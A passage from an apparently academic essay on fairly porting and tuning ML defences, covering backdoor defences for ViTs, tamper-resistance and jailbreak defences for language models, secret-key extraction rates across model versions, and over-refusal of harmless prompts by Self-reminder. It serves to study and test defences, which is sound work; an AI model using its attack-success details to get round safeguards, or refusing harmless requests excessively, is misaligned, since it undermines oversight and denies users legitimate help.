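It is easy to put a change in the wrong row. The layer numbers chosen by Lee and colleagues must come from tuning, though they look like rescaling because deeper models need higher numbers. LLaDA-8B and LLaDA-1.5 are the same size but got layers 25 and 22, and no rule based on size can produce both. Similarly, *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* dropped its sparsity term because earlier research had found that ViTs tolerate heavy pruning. That finding suggests the change is harmless, but it doesn't show that the port needed it.

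### When a port is still the same defence

After enough changes, a port becomes a new method with an old name. Counting the changed lines of code won't reveal when this happens, since one line can remove the idea behind a defence, and a complete rewrite can preserve it. A better test starts from how the defence is supposed to work:

1. **State the mechanism in one sentence.** The sentence should come from the original paper and be specific enough to be false of the closest rival method. If it is false of the port, the port is a different defence.
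2. **Look for the mechanism on the target family.** Most papers include some measurement, besides the final score, to show that their explanation is right. The tester repeats that measurement on the port.
3. **Try the change in the source setting.** If the changed version can run there, it should match the original within the tolerance set for the acceptance test.

A port that passes the first step but not the others can keep the name, with a label that states the change.

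For Trapping and Removing, the sentence could be "A small branch learns the trigger before the main network does, loss terms keep the two apart, and discarding the branch removes the backdoor." The ViT port fits it. For the second step, a tester can check whether, early in training, the branch has higher attack success and lower clean accuracy than the main network, as Zhu and colleagues found on a convolutional network. The third step may be impossible because a branch of transformer blocks has no obvious place in a convolutional network.

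Ablation experiments, which remove one part of a method at a time, help identify the parts a port must keep. With all its extra loss terms, Trapping and Removing had an average attack success rate of 0.48% over five attacks. Without the term that drives the branches' predictions apart, the rate was 89.13%, so a port that dropped this term would lose an essential part of the defence.

TAR-V, the version of TAR whose simulated attacker takes one step instead of 64, is a harder case. One could reasonably argue that the number of steps is just a setting, since both versions train the model to withstand simulated fine-tuning. But that loose description also fits Booster, another defence in TamperBench. Booster penalises the amount by which one step of harmful fine-tuning would reduce the loss on harmful data. In simplified form, the terms that the two defences minimise are

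Booster: L_harm(θ) − L_harm(θ − η∇L_harm(θ))

TAR-V: L_TR(θ − η∇L_attack(θ))

TAR-V and Booster both simulate exactly one attacker step. TAR differs from Booster partly because its simulated attacker continues past the first step, and a description of TAR that includes this is false of TAR-V. So TAR-V fails the first step of the test and is arguably as close to Booster as to TAR.

The weakness of this verdict is that the sentence doesn't define how many steps count as "keeps going". A version with 32 steps is surely still TAR, but one with four might not be. The second step is more useful for these cases. The tester attacks the finished model for 64 steps and checks whether the attacker's loss stays high until the end. If a four-step version passes, it is a way of running TAR with less compute. If TAR-V passed too, the sentence would be wrong about what makes TAR work, and the tester should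 rewrite it.

### Two repairs in TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues documented two repairs to the defences they ported. One was to CTRL, which rewrites training data to lower the perplexity of the responses, on the theory that safe responses tend to be more predictable. In the original paper, training runs for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. In TamperBench this made the model lose its general abilities, so Hossain and colleagues reduced the number to 5.

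This helps CTRL's utility. It might weaken the protection, because the model gets a tenth of the training, but they report no comparison of the two settings. The repair was also incomplete. In the main experiments, CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09. The questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 0.10. In an earlier check of CTRL, the model kept repeating the reasoning and answer from one of the worked examples in its prompt.

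Hossain and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on the same kind of data without CTRL's rewriting and saw a similar drop, which shows that the fine-tuning alone can cause the damage. On balance the change helps the baseline, but not enough for the comparison to show what CTRL could do with a sound training recipe.

SDD trains a model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, so that anyone who later fine-tunes it on harmful data also damages its general abilities. Hossain and colleagues found that the original learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ had little effect and raised it 40-fold to 2 × 10⁻⁵. The higher rate probably strengthens the protection, at some risk to utility, because larger updates move the model further from its original weights.

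If the published learning rate does almost nothing in the new code, that code may differ from the original somewhere else, such as in the batch size or the number of updates, and a higher learning rate could hide the difference. Running the official code at the original rate would help to show whether such a difference is the cause. Hossain and colleagues ran the official code for RSN-Tune but report no such run for SDD.

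Both changes were attempts to help the baseline, which makes a poor result more convincing. Even at the higher learning rate, SDD's average score under malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, so the low learning rate can't explain its poor result. But Hossain and colleagues describe no similar attempt to help T-Vaccine, whose MMLU-Pro scores collapsed on the Llama models just as CTRL's did. They also write in the main text that all seven defences used default hyperparameters, and mention the two exceptions only in an appendix.

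### How much redesign to give the baselines

A proposed method usually gets every kind of change because its inventors develop it on the target family. Lee and colleagues, for example, chose layers and thresholds for each of their three models but ran the main competing method, DiffuGuard, in its default configuration. DiffuGuard adds randomness to the choice of which predicted tokens to keep, then checks blocks of the response and regenerates unsafe ones.

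On Dream-7B, DiffuGuard's default configuration raised average attack success from 18.5% to 42.2% on one set of harmful requests. Depending on the attack, between 89% and 97% of the model's responses with DiffuGuard were broken, meaning empty, repetitive or containing tokens that were neither English nor numbers. Without a defence, at most 7% were broken.

Hazimeh and colleagues also tested DiffuGuard on Dream-7B, and average attack success fell from 44.27% to 19.71%. The two papers used different attacks and judges, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, DiffuGuard more than halved attack success in one paper and more than doubled it in the other, and a faulty setup in one of them is a likely explanation. The broken text suggests that the fault was in the setup used by Lee and colleagues. However, the fault can't affect every kind of prompt, because Dream-7B scored 33.9% on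 school mathematics problems both with and without DiffuGuard.

There is a good case for changing baselines as little as possible. Readers can trace a minimal port back to the original and tell which decisions came from the inventors and which from the people porting it. The people porting a defence rarely know it as well as its inventors do, so an ambitious redesign may be worse than the original, and its failure would be weak evidence about the defence itself. Redesign also gives more choices to a team that is promoting its own method, and the team can easily stop improving the baseline once it performs respectably but still worse than that method.

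The argument for making a serious effort to adapt a baseline is that leaving it at its defaults is also a choice, which usually favours the new method. If a team redesigns its own method for Dream-7B but leaves the rival method producing broken text, it is mainly comparing a working program with a broken one.

The second argument is stronger whenever a paper claims that its method is better than another on the target family. Baselines should then get every change they need to run, any rescaling that follows a clear rule, and repairs for failures that a user would notice without knowing the attack results, such as broken text or exam scores no better than guessing. A team doesn't have to improve a baseline beyond that, because it can't be expected to supply ideas that nobody has had yet. If it improves a baseline anyway, it can report the improved version next to the plain port. A team that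 can manage only a minimal port can still publish it, but should claim only to have beaten the defence as released.

Baselines that need little or no porting are also useful, because a bad port can't explain their results. Self-reminder adds a safety instruction to the prompt, so it doesn't depend on the model's layers or the order in which it writes text. On Dream-7B, its average attack success was lower than that of Lee and colleagues' method on all three sets of harmful requests (14.7% compared with 19.3% on HarmBench, for example). But it refused 51.9% of the harmless prompts in a test of excessive caution, compared with 23.7% for their method. On LLaDA-8B it failed, and average attack success rose from 41.4% to 50.7% on one of the sets.

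### A record that another team could use

A short record of each change would let another team repeat or undo it. This one describes the change to SDD, using what Hossain and colleagues report:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original component | Learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replacement | Learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Purpose | Repair |
| Reason | Little defence effect at the original rate |
| Evidence | A statement that this happened, without scores at the original rate |
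| Effect in the source setting | In a repeat of a published experiment, the defence resisted fine-tuning on 10 examples, and fine-tuning on 50 or 100 examples lowered MMLU-Pro scores. The numbers differed from the published ones. |

The filled-in table has no score at the original learning rate. A single score at that rate would let readers judge whether the repair was necessary. A score from the official code at the same rate would also help show whether the copy caused the problem.

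The record should include the settings left at their defaults, because "default" can mean the values in the paper or those in a particular version of the code. Lee and colleagues say they used DiffuGuard's default configuration and refer readers to a table of its settings, but the cross-reference is broken and the paper has no such table. Readers can't tell from the paper whether those settings produced the broken text on Dream-7B.

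### Unidentified model versions

Even a complete record of changes is of limited use if readers can't identify the model. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 72 papers on language models and security that met their criteria, drawn from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls, such as test data leaking into training, and found at least one in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers judged present or likely.

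The most common pitfall was failing to identify the model precisely, for example by leaving out the snapshot (the dated version behind a product name) or the quantisation level (the number of bits used to store each weight). It was present in 53 papers and partly present in another nine, and none of the 62 discussed it. The sample covers much more than defences. Without these details, another team that gets a different result can't tell whether the port or the model caused it, although a missing version number doesn't make the original result wrong.

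Evertz and colleagues also measured how often different versions of the same model reveal a secret. They gave models a secret key with instructions to keep it confidential, then made 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 types of attack. One snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.63% of attempts, and the next snapshot revealed it in 16.11%. Llama 3.1 8B revealed it in 10.04% of attempts with 8-bit weights and 32.33% with 2-bit weights.

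People distribute open-weight models in many versions under one name, so Evertz and colleagues recommend reporting the exact snapshot or commit, and the quantisation level for open models. Even the quantisation level may not be enough to identify the version. On CodeLlama 7B with 8-bit weights, now an old model, the attacks succeeded 14.29% of the time with Ollama's version and 63.27% with TheBloke's. Two teams could both report using an 8-bit CodeLlama 7B and measure attack success rates 49 points apart before either added a defence.

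## Measuring and equalising tuning effort

Once a port runs on a clearly identified model, testers still have to choose its hyperparameters. They usually run a sweep, a series of trials with different settings, and keep the best result. A method that gets a longer or better-aimed sweep than another can win without being better. Preventing this requires a way to measure the effort spent tuning each method.

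### Four ways to count effort

The number of trials is the simplest measure of tuning effort. In *Show Your Work*, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) use a trial, meaning one training run and its evaluation, as the basic unit of experimental effort. They note that trials usually convert easily into hours on an accelerator, such as a graphics processor (GPU), or into the price of renting one.

Counting computing hours matters when methods differ in speed. Card and colleagues compared three versions of a text classifier. Simple word vectors did best with under two hours of computing, adding a larger pretrained network with frozen weights did best with between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuning that network did best with ten days. But hours also depend on the hardware and on how well the code is optimised. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026), a survey of optimisers (the algorithms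 that update a model's weights during training), adds that measures of efficiency can conflict. One optimiser may need less data than another but take longer per step.

Human hours are harder to count, since hardly anyone records the time spent reading error messages or trying settings by hand. Card and colleagues call manual search the least reproducible search method, because different people make different decisions after each result. They also checked 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, and none reported everything they recommend reporting about how an experiment was run and tuned.

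Tuning effort is least visible when it went into choosing the search range. A team that has worked on its own defence for a year knows roughly which learning rates work badly and leaves them out. Its sweep may contain only ten trials, but the range reflects a year of earlier experiments.

| Measure | What it counts | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | Chances to find good settings | Differences in the cost of a trial |
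| Accelerator hours | Computing cost | Slow code or different hardware |
| Human hours | Debugging and tuning by hand | Differences in skill and familiarity |
| Search range | What the team knew when the sweep began | The work it took to learn that |

### The expected best of n trials

The advantage of extra trials can be calculated. Suppose a tester draws each trial's settings at random and independently from a fixed range, and let F(v) be the probability that a single trial scores v or less. The best of n trials is v or less only if all n trials are, so

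P(best ≤ v) = F(v)ⁿ

Now let F(v⁻) be the probability that a single trial scores strictly less than v. The best score is exactly v with probability F(v)ⁿ − F(v⁻)ⁿ. Multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding up gives the formula that Card and colleagues use:

expected best of n = Σ v × ( F(v)ⁿ − F(v⁻)ⁿ )

To see how large the effect can be, compare a method with itself. Its configurations score 40, 50, 60 or 70, each with equal chance, and higher is better. One copy of the method gets a single trial, which scores 55 on average. The other gets four:

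| Score v | F(v) | F(v)⁴ | Chance that the best of four is v | Score × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.0039 | 0.0039 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.0625 | 0.0586 | 2.93 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.3164 | 0.2539 | 15.23 |
| 70 | 1.00 | 1.0000 | 0.6836 | 47.85 |

The last column adds up to about 66.2, so tuning alone produces a gap of 11 points between two copies of the same method. The copy with four trials wins about 65% of such comparisons, ties 25% and loses 10%. Further trials help less and less, with an average of 69.0 for eight trials and almost exactly 70 for twenty. The same formula works for attack success, where lower is better, when applied to the share of attacks that fail.

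A tester can use the scores from one long sweep to estimate F, and then calculate the expected best score for every smaller budget without any new runs. Card and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve. In one example, they ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and a convolutional network. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than about ten trials, and the convolutional network had the higher score with more. Comparing the two methods after five trials each would probably have produced a different winner from comparing them after fifty.

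This estimate is slightly too low, because it treats the recorded scores as if the tester could draw the same one twice. If four trials scored 40, 50, 60 and 70, the best score was 70, but the formula returns 66.2. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compares this estimator with alternatives, including an unbiased one. The formula also assumes random search, so it can't be used for hand-tuned settings.

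The gain is real if better settings caused the 70, because anyone who copies them gets the benefit. If a lucky seed caused it, a new run will average 55 again. The tester should therefore choose the winner on one set of data and report its score on another. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) has a good procedure. It runs about 400 random trials per data set, picks the best configuration so far on validation data, and reports that configuration's score on test data. It repeats the selection for 15 random orderings of the trials. Every search starts with the method's default settings, so the curve begins with the result a user would get without tuning.

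### When equal trials are unequal

Trials of different methods can take different amounts of computing time, so giving every method 20 trials may not be fair. Fine-Pruning starts from a finished model, while each trial of Trapping and Removing needs a whole training run. In *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) found that adversarial training took up to seven times as much computing time as ordinary training. At that ratio, 28 ordinary runs would take as long as four adversarial ones. If both methods had the scores in the example above, the one with 28 runs would reach almost 70 and the one with four would reach 66.2.

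Equal trials suit a researcher who wants to know what each method can achieve, and equal hours suit a user with a fixed computing budget. Publishing the curves on both scales lets both readers find the comparison they need.

Methods also differ in how many settings they have. Trying every combination of two values per setting takes 8 trials for three settings and 128 for seven. Mendes and colleagues studied models that train first on clean images and then on adversarial ones. Giving each phase its own learning rate, momentum and batch size increased the number of configurations from 320 to 2,560. It reduced the error on attacked images by up to 43% for some choices of the other settings. But the best configuration with separate settings reduced the error by only 5% on average compared with the best with shared ones. With a small tuning budget, a team could easily miss an improvement of that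 size in a space eight times as large. The full study covered 19,208 configurations and took about 50,000 GPU hours, which few teams could devote to a baseline.

Choosing a good search range can matter more than running more trials. Suppose one team in the example already knows which settings score 40 or 50 and leaves them out. Its first trial scores 65 on average. A team that searches the full range needs three trials to reach 64.4 and four to reach 66.2, so the first team's knowledge helps it more than two extra trials would. In a comparison of ported defences, this knowledge usually favours the new method because its inventors developed it on the target family.

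### How the search range can reverse a conclusion

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, show that the range alone can decide which method wins. They trained a small language model with two optimisers, Nesterov and Heavy Ball, which both use momentum (a running average of earlier updates). They ran each combination of optimiser and learning-rate grid ten times. Nesterov did better on a grid of nine learning rates (1, 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40), but Heavy Ball did better on a grid of four (10, 20, 30 and 40).

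Within each grid, both optimisers had the same number of trials and the same range. The longer grid includes all four learning rates from the shorter one, so unless chance explains the reversal, Nesterov's best learning rate must be one of the five that the shorter grid leaves out. This can happen without any cheating, since 10, 20, 30, 40 is a natural grid to choose.

Cooper and colleagues' other example involves a setting that people rarely tune, the small constant ε in the optimiser Adam. Adam divides each update by a running measure of gradient size plus ε. In a well-known experiment on CIFAR-10, plain SGD and Heavy Ball beat Adam. When Cooper and colleagues repeated the experiment and tuned ε as well as the learning rate, all three optimisers did about equally well. The best values of ε were enormous, and with a large enough ε the division hardly varies between weights, so Adam behaves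 much like Heavy Ball. One could object that Adam caught up only because it stopped working like Adam. Tuning could likewise switch off the mechanism a defence is named after, if the range for one of its settings is wide enough.

Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon who chooses the search ranges and random seeds to mislead people. A procedure is safe for a time budget t if the demon can't use it to support both a claim and its opposite within that time. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) explains that a research community could reasonably accept one of two conflicting experiments, or neither, but should not accept a procedure that would approve both.

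Their solution is a defended random search. The tester runs K × R random trials, splits them into R groups of K, and draws a conclusion only if every group supports it. If the groups disagree, the tester concludes nothing. The guarantee requires a limit on how much the allowed search ranges can differ. No set of configurations may be more than e^γ times as likely under one range as under another. The procedure is then safe for time t if

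R ≥ √( t × e^(γK) / K )

The number of groups grows only with the square root of t, so an honest tester needs much less computing time than the demon. But the number of groups also grows exponentially with γ and K. Suppose that each group has 10 trials, each trial takes one unit of time, and t is 1,000. The tester then needs 170 trials (17 groups) if γ is 0.1, but almost 15,000 trials if γ is 1.

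The guarantee is therefore practical only when people already nearly agree on the range. Random draws from the two learning-rate grids would not qualify, because a learning rate of 5 can be drawn from only one of them. The theorem guarantees only that the procedure can't be made to support both a conclusion and its opposite, not that the conclusion is true.

In their experiment, Cooper and colleagues used a looser version based on majority votes among random subsets of trials. It rejected the claim that SGD beats Adam in 78.8% of votes, which was enough for a conclusion at a threshold of 75% but not at 80%. Their more practical advice is to report how the range was chosen and to widen it until performance starts to get worse. A best value at the edge of the range suggests that the range was too narrow.

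### Evidence from training optimisers

The best measurements of the effects of unequal tuning come from research on optimisers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 optimisers for training language models, including AdamW, the usual baseline. Earlier papers had claimed that newer optimisers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. None was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. Speed here means how much training data AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by how much the other optimiser used.

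Many of the earlier papers had copied AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. On a model with 100 million parameters, Wen and colleagues made AdamW about twice as fast by changing only the learning rate, a gain as large as most of the claimed improvements. Giving every optimiser the same settings doesn't solve the problem, because the best settings differ between optimisers. The best weight decay, which controls how strongly training shrinks the weights, was about 0.6 for Lion but about 0.1 for AdamW.

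For the smaller models, Wen and colleagues started near each optimiser's published settings and varied one setting at a time. They kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and continued until no single change did. This can miss improvements that require changing two settings together. Full sweeps required too much compute for the largest models, so they fitted a curve to the best settings at smaller sizes and extrapolated. To check the extrapolation, they ran a full sweep of AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the sweep's best.

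A check on AdamW alone can't show that the extrapolation works equally well for other optimisers, and the figure of 1.1 is disputed. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and three newer optimisers (Muon, SOAP and Shampoo) on a 190-million-parameter model. They then adjusted the learning rate and weight decay for larger models, using a learning-rate formula derived for each optimiser. The newer optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. As a check, they doubled and halved the adjusted settings for all four optimisers and found no improvement.

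When they kept the settings unchanged instead, the advantage quickly disappeared. They also adjusted Muon's settings with a simple rule that works well for AdamW, and Muon's advantage at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1 times. A rule that looks neutral can favour the method it was made for. The two studies also used different data and batch sizes, so tuning may not explain all of their disagreement. But both found that poor tuning can create or hide an advantage as large as the one being measured, and neither found the twofold speedup that many papers had claimed.

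Results from AlgoPerf, a benchmark of training speed, show how much tuning for each task helps. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) ran 100 configurations of four optimisers on nine tasks, including translation, speech recognition and image classification. They scored each configuration on each task by dividing the time allowed by the time it needed to reach a target. If a run missed the target, they estimated the time needed from its progress. Configurations that needed more than twice the time allowed scored zero.

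| Optimiser | Settings searched | Best single configuration for all tasks | Best configuration for each task | Share of score kept | Configurations averaging 0.20 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 3 | 0.989 | 1.509 | 65.5% | 70% |
| DiLoCo | 4 | 0.786 | 1.279 | 61.4% | 1% |
| Muon | 5 | 0.927 | 1.973 | 47.0% | 71% |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 0.583 | 1.403 | 41.5% | 85% |

Muon is clearly the fastest if the user can tune it for each task, but NAdamW is slightly faster if one configuration has to be used for every task. DiLoCo had the highest expected score with up to five trials because almost none of its configurations failed, but NAdamW and Muon overtook it with more trials. The optimisers with more settings kept less of their tuned score, although four optimisers are too few to establish a pattern. The number of settings doesn't predict failures well, since NAdamW had the fewest settings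 and failed 70% of the time. Some of the benefit of tuning for each task may not be repeatable, because choosing nine separate winners leaves more room for chance than choosing one.

Kasimbeg and colleagues also separated the effect of settings from that of code by comparing two implementations of Muon, each with its own settings. Changing the software framework raised the benchmark score by 0.012, and dividing the work better among processors added 0.017. Switching to the other implementation's settings then added 0.109, nearly four times as much as the two code changes together.

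Their benchmark also includes an entry called AdEMAMix that finished second out of 13 but was, by accident, effectively a well-tuned AdamW. AdEMAMix's distinctive part was supposed to switch on gradually over 500,000 training steps, and no task lasted anywhere near that long. A version that really used this part finished twelfth.

No single number of trials is enough for every comparison. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) tested algorithms that learn to choose actions, with 200 trials for each combination of algorithm and data set. On tasks with continuous actions, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. On tasks with a fixed list of actions, the ranking mostly settled within 10 to 25 trials, while scores continued to rise. Before ending a comparison, the tester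 should therefore check that both the best scores and the ranking of the methods have stopped changing.

### What carries over to defences

The best-of-n calculation applies to any method tuned by random sweep, including a defence. Moving settings between models is also difficult for defences, and probably harder in a port than in the work of Qiu and colleagues. They only made a model of the same design larger, whereas a port to a different family changes the design.

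The sizes of these effects don't carry over to defences, since a twofold gain in training speed can't be used to predict how many points tuning a defence would take off attack success. Evidence on defences is thinner and mostly concerns adversarial training on small image classifiers, although TamperBench also tuned some of its defences. *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues, 2019) varied the share of training images replaced by adversarial ones and the largest change allowed to each pixel. For handwritten digits, the best values in a 50-trial grid search were 86% and 0.49. For photographs of house numbers, they were 48% and 0.049. The data and the network both differed, so the experiment can't show which was responsible, but copying the settings from one case to the other would clearly have been a mistake.

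Tuning a defence also differs from tuning an optimiser in two ways. A defence has to limit attack success and preserve utility at once, whereas optimisers in these studies have one main goal, to reach a low loss or a target score quickly. An attacker can also change tactics in response to a defence, while the text used to measure a language model's loss stays the same whichever optimiser is used.

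### The tuning problem for a defence

If a sweep looks only at attack success, it can choose a model that is useless for everything else. The tester therefore needs a limit on lost utility:

minimise over h in H: ASR_tune(h)

subject to: U(h) ≥ U₀ − β

Here h is one choice of hyperparameters, H is the search range, and ASR_tune is the attack success rate under the attacks used for tuning. U is the defended model's utility, U₀ is the undefended model's utility, and β is the largest utility loss the user will accept. The tuning budget separately limits how many values of h the tester can try.

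Duesterwald and colleagues solved a version of this problem by discarding every trial that lost too much clean accuracy and keeping the most robust of the rest. On the house numbers, their undefended model classified 99.3% of clean images correctly. With no limit on lost accuracy, the best configuration in a 50-trial grid search classified 40.0% of attacked images correctly but only 70.9% of clean ones. When the loss was limited to 14 points, the best configuration classified 38.3% of attacked images and 85.6% of clean ones correctly. The limit therefore reduced robustness by 1.7 points and raised clean accuracy by 14.7 points.

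The tester should choose β before the sweep, based on what the application can tolerate, and use the same value for every method. A team that chose β afterwards could pick the value that makes its own defence look best. Comparing whole trade-off curves largely avoids this problem. A language model may need more than one limit, for example one on lost knowledge and another on how often it refuses harmless requests.

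The limit also changes what a trial is worth, because trials that break it don't count. If a share q of the configurations in the range meets the limit, the chance that n random trials find none of them is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If each trial independently has a q = 10% chance of meeting the utility limit, the chance that all 20 trials miss it is about 12%. A defence that often damages utility may therefore need more trials to produce one acceptable model. If none of its trials meets the limit, the results table should show this. The defence may be unable to meet the limit, or the search may have been too short or used the wrong range.

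### Separate attacks for tuning and testing

A sweep that minimises success under one attack can find settings that work only against that attack. Suppose one configuration has an attack success rate of 5% under attack A and 40% under attack B, and another has 10% and 15%. A tester who tunes with attack A will choose the first. If the tester also uses A for the final test, the paper will report 5% and nobody will notice the 40% under attack B.

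Testing on new images doesn't solve this problem. Duesterwald and colleagues tuned on one set of images and tested on another, which is good practice, but they used PGD for both. Their 38.3% result shows that robustness to PGD carried over to new images, but not whether the chosen settings also resist a different kind of attack.

Some settings reduce measured attack success by making the attack fail rather than by making the model safer. Sabre's evaluation code did this by accident when it hid the gradients an attack needs. A sweep makes such accidents more likely to be published, because it tries many configurations and selects the one against which the tuning attack does worst. More trials then lower the attack success rate without making the model safer.

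A test with a second attack would add nothing if the tuning attack were known to be the strongest that the threat model allows, but the DEEPSEC team argued that nobody can prove that an attack is the strongest. Tuning on the exact backdoor used in the test would also give a defence information that the defender in the threat model for Trapping and Removing lacks.

Using separate attacks for tuning and final testing can also save computing time. The tuning attack has to run in every trial, but it can be a fast one as long as it ranks the settings roughly correctly. The slower attack runs only on the final models. Mendes and colleagues tried a related shortcut inside training. They used fewer attack steps, down to the single step of FGSM, to predict which settings would work well for full PGD training, and this made their search up to 2.1 times as efficient. A known risk is that models trained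 with FGSM can suddenly lose their robustness during training and can be vulnerable to PGD, so a strong final test is needed to catch these failures.

The test attack should stay within the threat model but work differently from the tuning attack. It could use another type of trigger for backdoor defences, or another method of constructing harmful prompts for a language model. Changing only the random seed is not enough. The same separation has to apply to every defence in the comparison, including the new one. If its inventors used an attack while developing the method, that attack counts as a tuning attack even if it was never part of the formal sweep. If a tester adjusts a setting after seeing the final results, the test attack has become a tuning attack, and the next final test needs a new attack.

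## Default settings or equal tuning

Testers have three main options when deciding which methods to tune. They can run every method at its default settings, which shows what a user would get from the released code. They can give every method the same tuning budget on the target family, which shows how well each can perform with that much tuning. Or they can keep the new method's settings fixed and tune only the baselines, which shows whether the new method still wins despite that disadvantage.

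The third policy deliberately favours the baselines by tuning them and leaving the new method at fixed settings. If the new method still wins, extra tuning can't explain the result. If it loses, the tester learns much less, because it might have won with tuning. The policy works only if the baselines were tuned thoroughly and the fixed settings didn't come from experiments on the target data.

A related approach is to train every method with one shared recipe. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compare more than twenty fast adversarial training methods using the same architectures, training schedule, optimiser, learning-rate policy and data augmentation, so that no method benefits from a more favourable configuration. But a shared recipe can suit one method better than another, just as AdamW and Lion needed very different weight decay in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. The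 resulting ranking is valid for that recipe and might change under a different one.

### A survey run at default settings

Abad and colleagues applied the first policy on a large scale. They first read 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences. About 80% of the papers included code. Over 73% of the defences were tested only on simple image sets such as MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of papers used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Most papers tested one to three types of model, usually including a ResNet. The default settings of a typical backdoor defence therefore probably come from tests on small images and convolutional networks.

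For their own experiments, they chose defences with public code that ran. The abstract counts 16 defences and the main text 15, perhaps because one of the 15 rows in the list names two defences. They tested these on three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and one vision transformer (ViT-B/16). The datasets were MNIST, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They used five attacks, most of which poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the training images, and also ran the defences on clean data. They ran more than 3,000 experiments in total, all with the default hyperparameters from the official code.

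One of the defences, Trap and Replace, steers the backdoor into a small part of the network and then replaces that part. On CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate after the defence was about 7% with DenseNet-121 and about 51% with ViT-B/16. Clean accuracy was about 63% on DenseNet-121 and stayed relatively high on the ViT, so the defence left the ViT usable but did not remove its backdoor.

Results also varied widely between datasets. Metasift, which filters the training data before training starts, was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K. It kept attack success at or below 1% and clean accuracy between roughly 66% and 80% on all four architectures. On CIFAR-100, however, the models it produced averaged only 12.6% clean accuracy, even when there was no attack.

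To measure how consistent a defence is across datasets, Abad and colleagues introduced the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS). For defence d, it is

MADS(d) = average over experiments e and datasets i of | ASR(d, e, i) − μ(d, e) |

Here ASR(d, e, i) is the attack success rate in experiment e on dataset i, and μ(d, e) is the mean of that experiment's rates over all datasets. Suppose a defence leaves attack success at 5%, 20% and 65% on three datasets. The mean is 30%, the differences from it are 25, 10 and 35 points, and the score is about 23. Lower scores mean more consistent results.

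A defence that leaves attack success at 90% on every dataset scores zero, so a low score doesn't mean that a defence is good. Only Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB came close to zero in the survey. On ImageNet-1K, the first two destroyed the model's clean accuracy and PDB failed completely.

MADS also can't show that a defence works poorly on one model family, because it compares datasets within the same experiment. Trap and Replace has one of the best scores despite the large difference between its results on DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16. A tester of ported defences could apply the same formula to architectures instead of datasets, which would give a score of 22 points for the rates of 7% and 51%.

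### Why defaults can't explain a failure

Abad and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on ViTs, and their data fit both. They say the result for Trap and Replace illustrates "CNN-specific tuning", which suggests that better settings might help. They also argue that ViTs require defences that use global patterns in an image, which suggests that some existing methods would fail with any settings.

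Suppose two defences each leave attack success at 51% on a ViT with default settings, so a table of default results shows no difference between them. A 20-trial sweep on that ViT then lowers attack success to 8% for the first defence but only to 47% for the second. The first needed different settings, while the second probably has a deeper problem, although a longer or better-aimed sweep might still find settings that work.

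The good result on DenseNet-121 shows that the code can work, so a basic bug is less likely, but it doesn't show how other settings would perform on a ViT. Trap and Replace was also unstable on the other convolutional networks, so the cause may not be specific to transformers.

Metasift worked on ImageNet-1K but failed on CIFAR-100, which hints that settings matter. A setting that suits one dataset could easily be wrong for the other, while it is hard to see why the idea behind a data filter would fail on the smaller and simpler dataset. Only a sweep of settings on CIFAR-100 could confirm this. The survey by Abad and colleagues shows that default settings often work poorly when a defence is ported, but its advice to design defences that are less sensitive to hyperparameters goes beyond its evidence, because they never varied a hyperparameter.

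They defend their choice of defaults by pointing out that most papers found their settings by experiment and gave no clear strategy for choosing them in an unfamiliar situation, so a practitioner would have little guidance besides the defaults. They call defaults the only fair and realistic option, but admit that this choice "probably did" lead them to underestimate several defences.

Realism is a convincing argument for testing defences at their default settings, since many users will never run a tuning sweep. The claim that only defaults are fair is much weaker, and its proponents' own guidelines don't require them. The guidelines recommend running a new defence at its defaults if the others run at theirs, and giving every defence the same tuning effort if any are tuned.

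### What tuning changed for Booster and TAR-V

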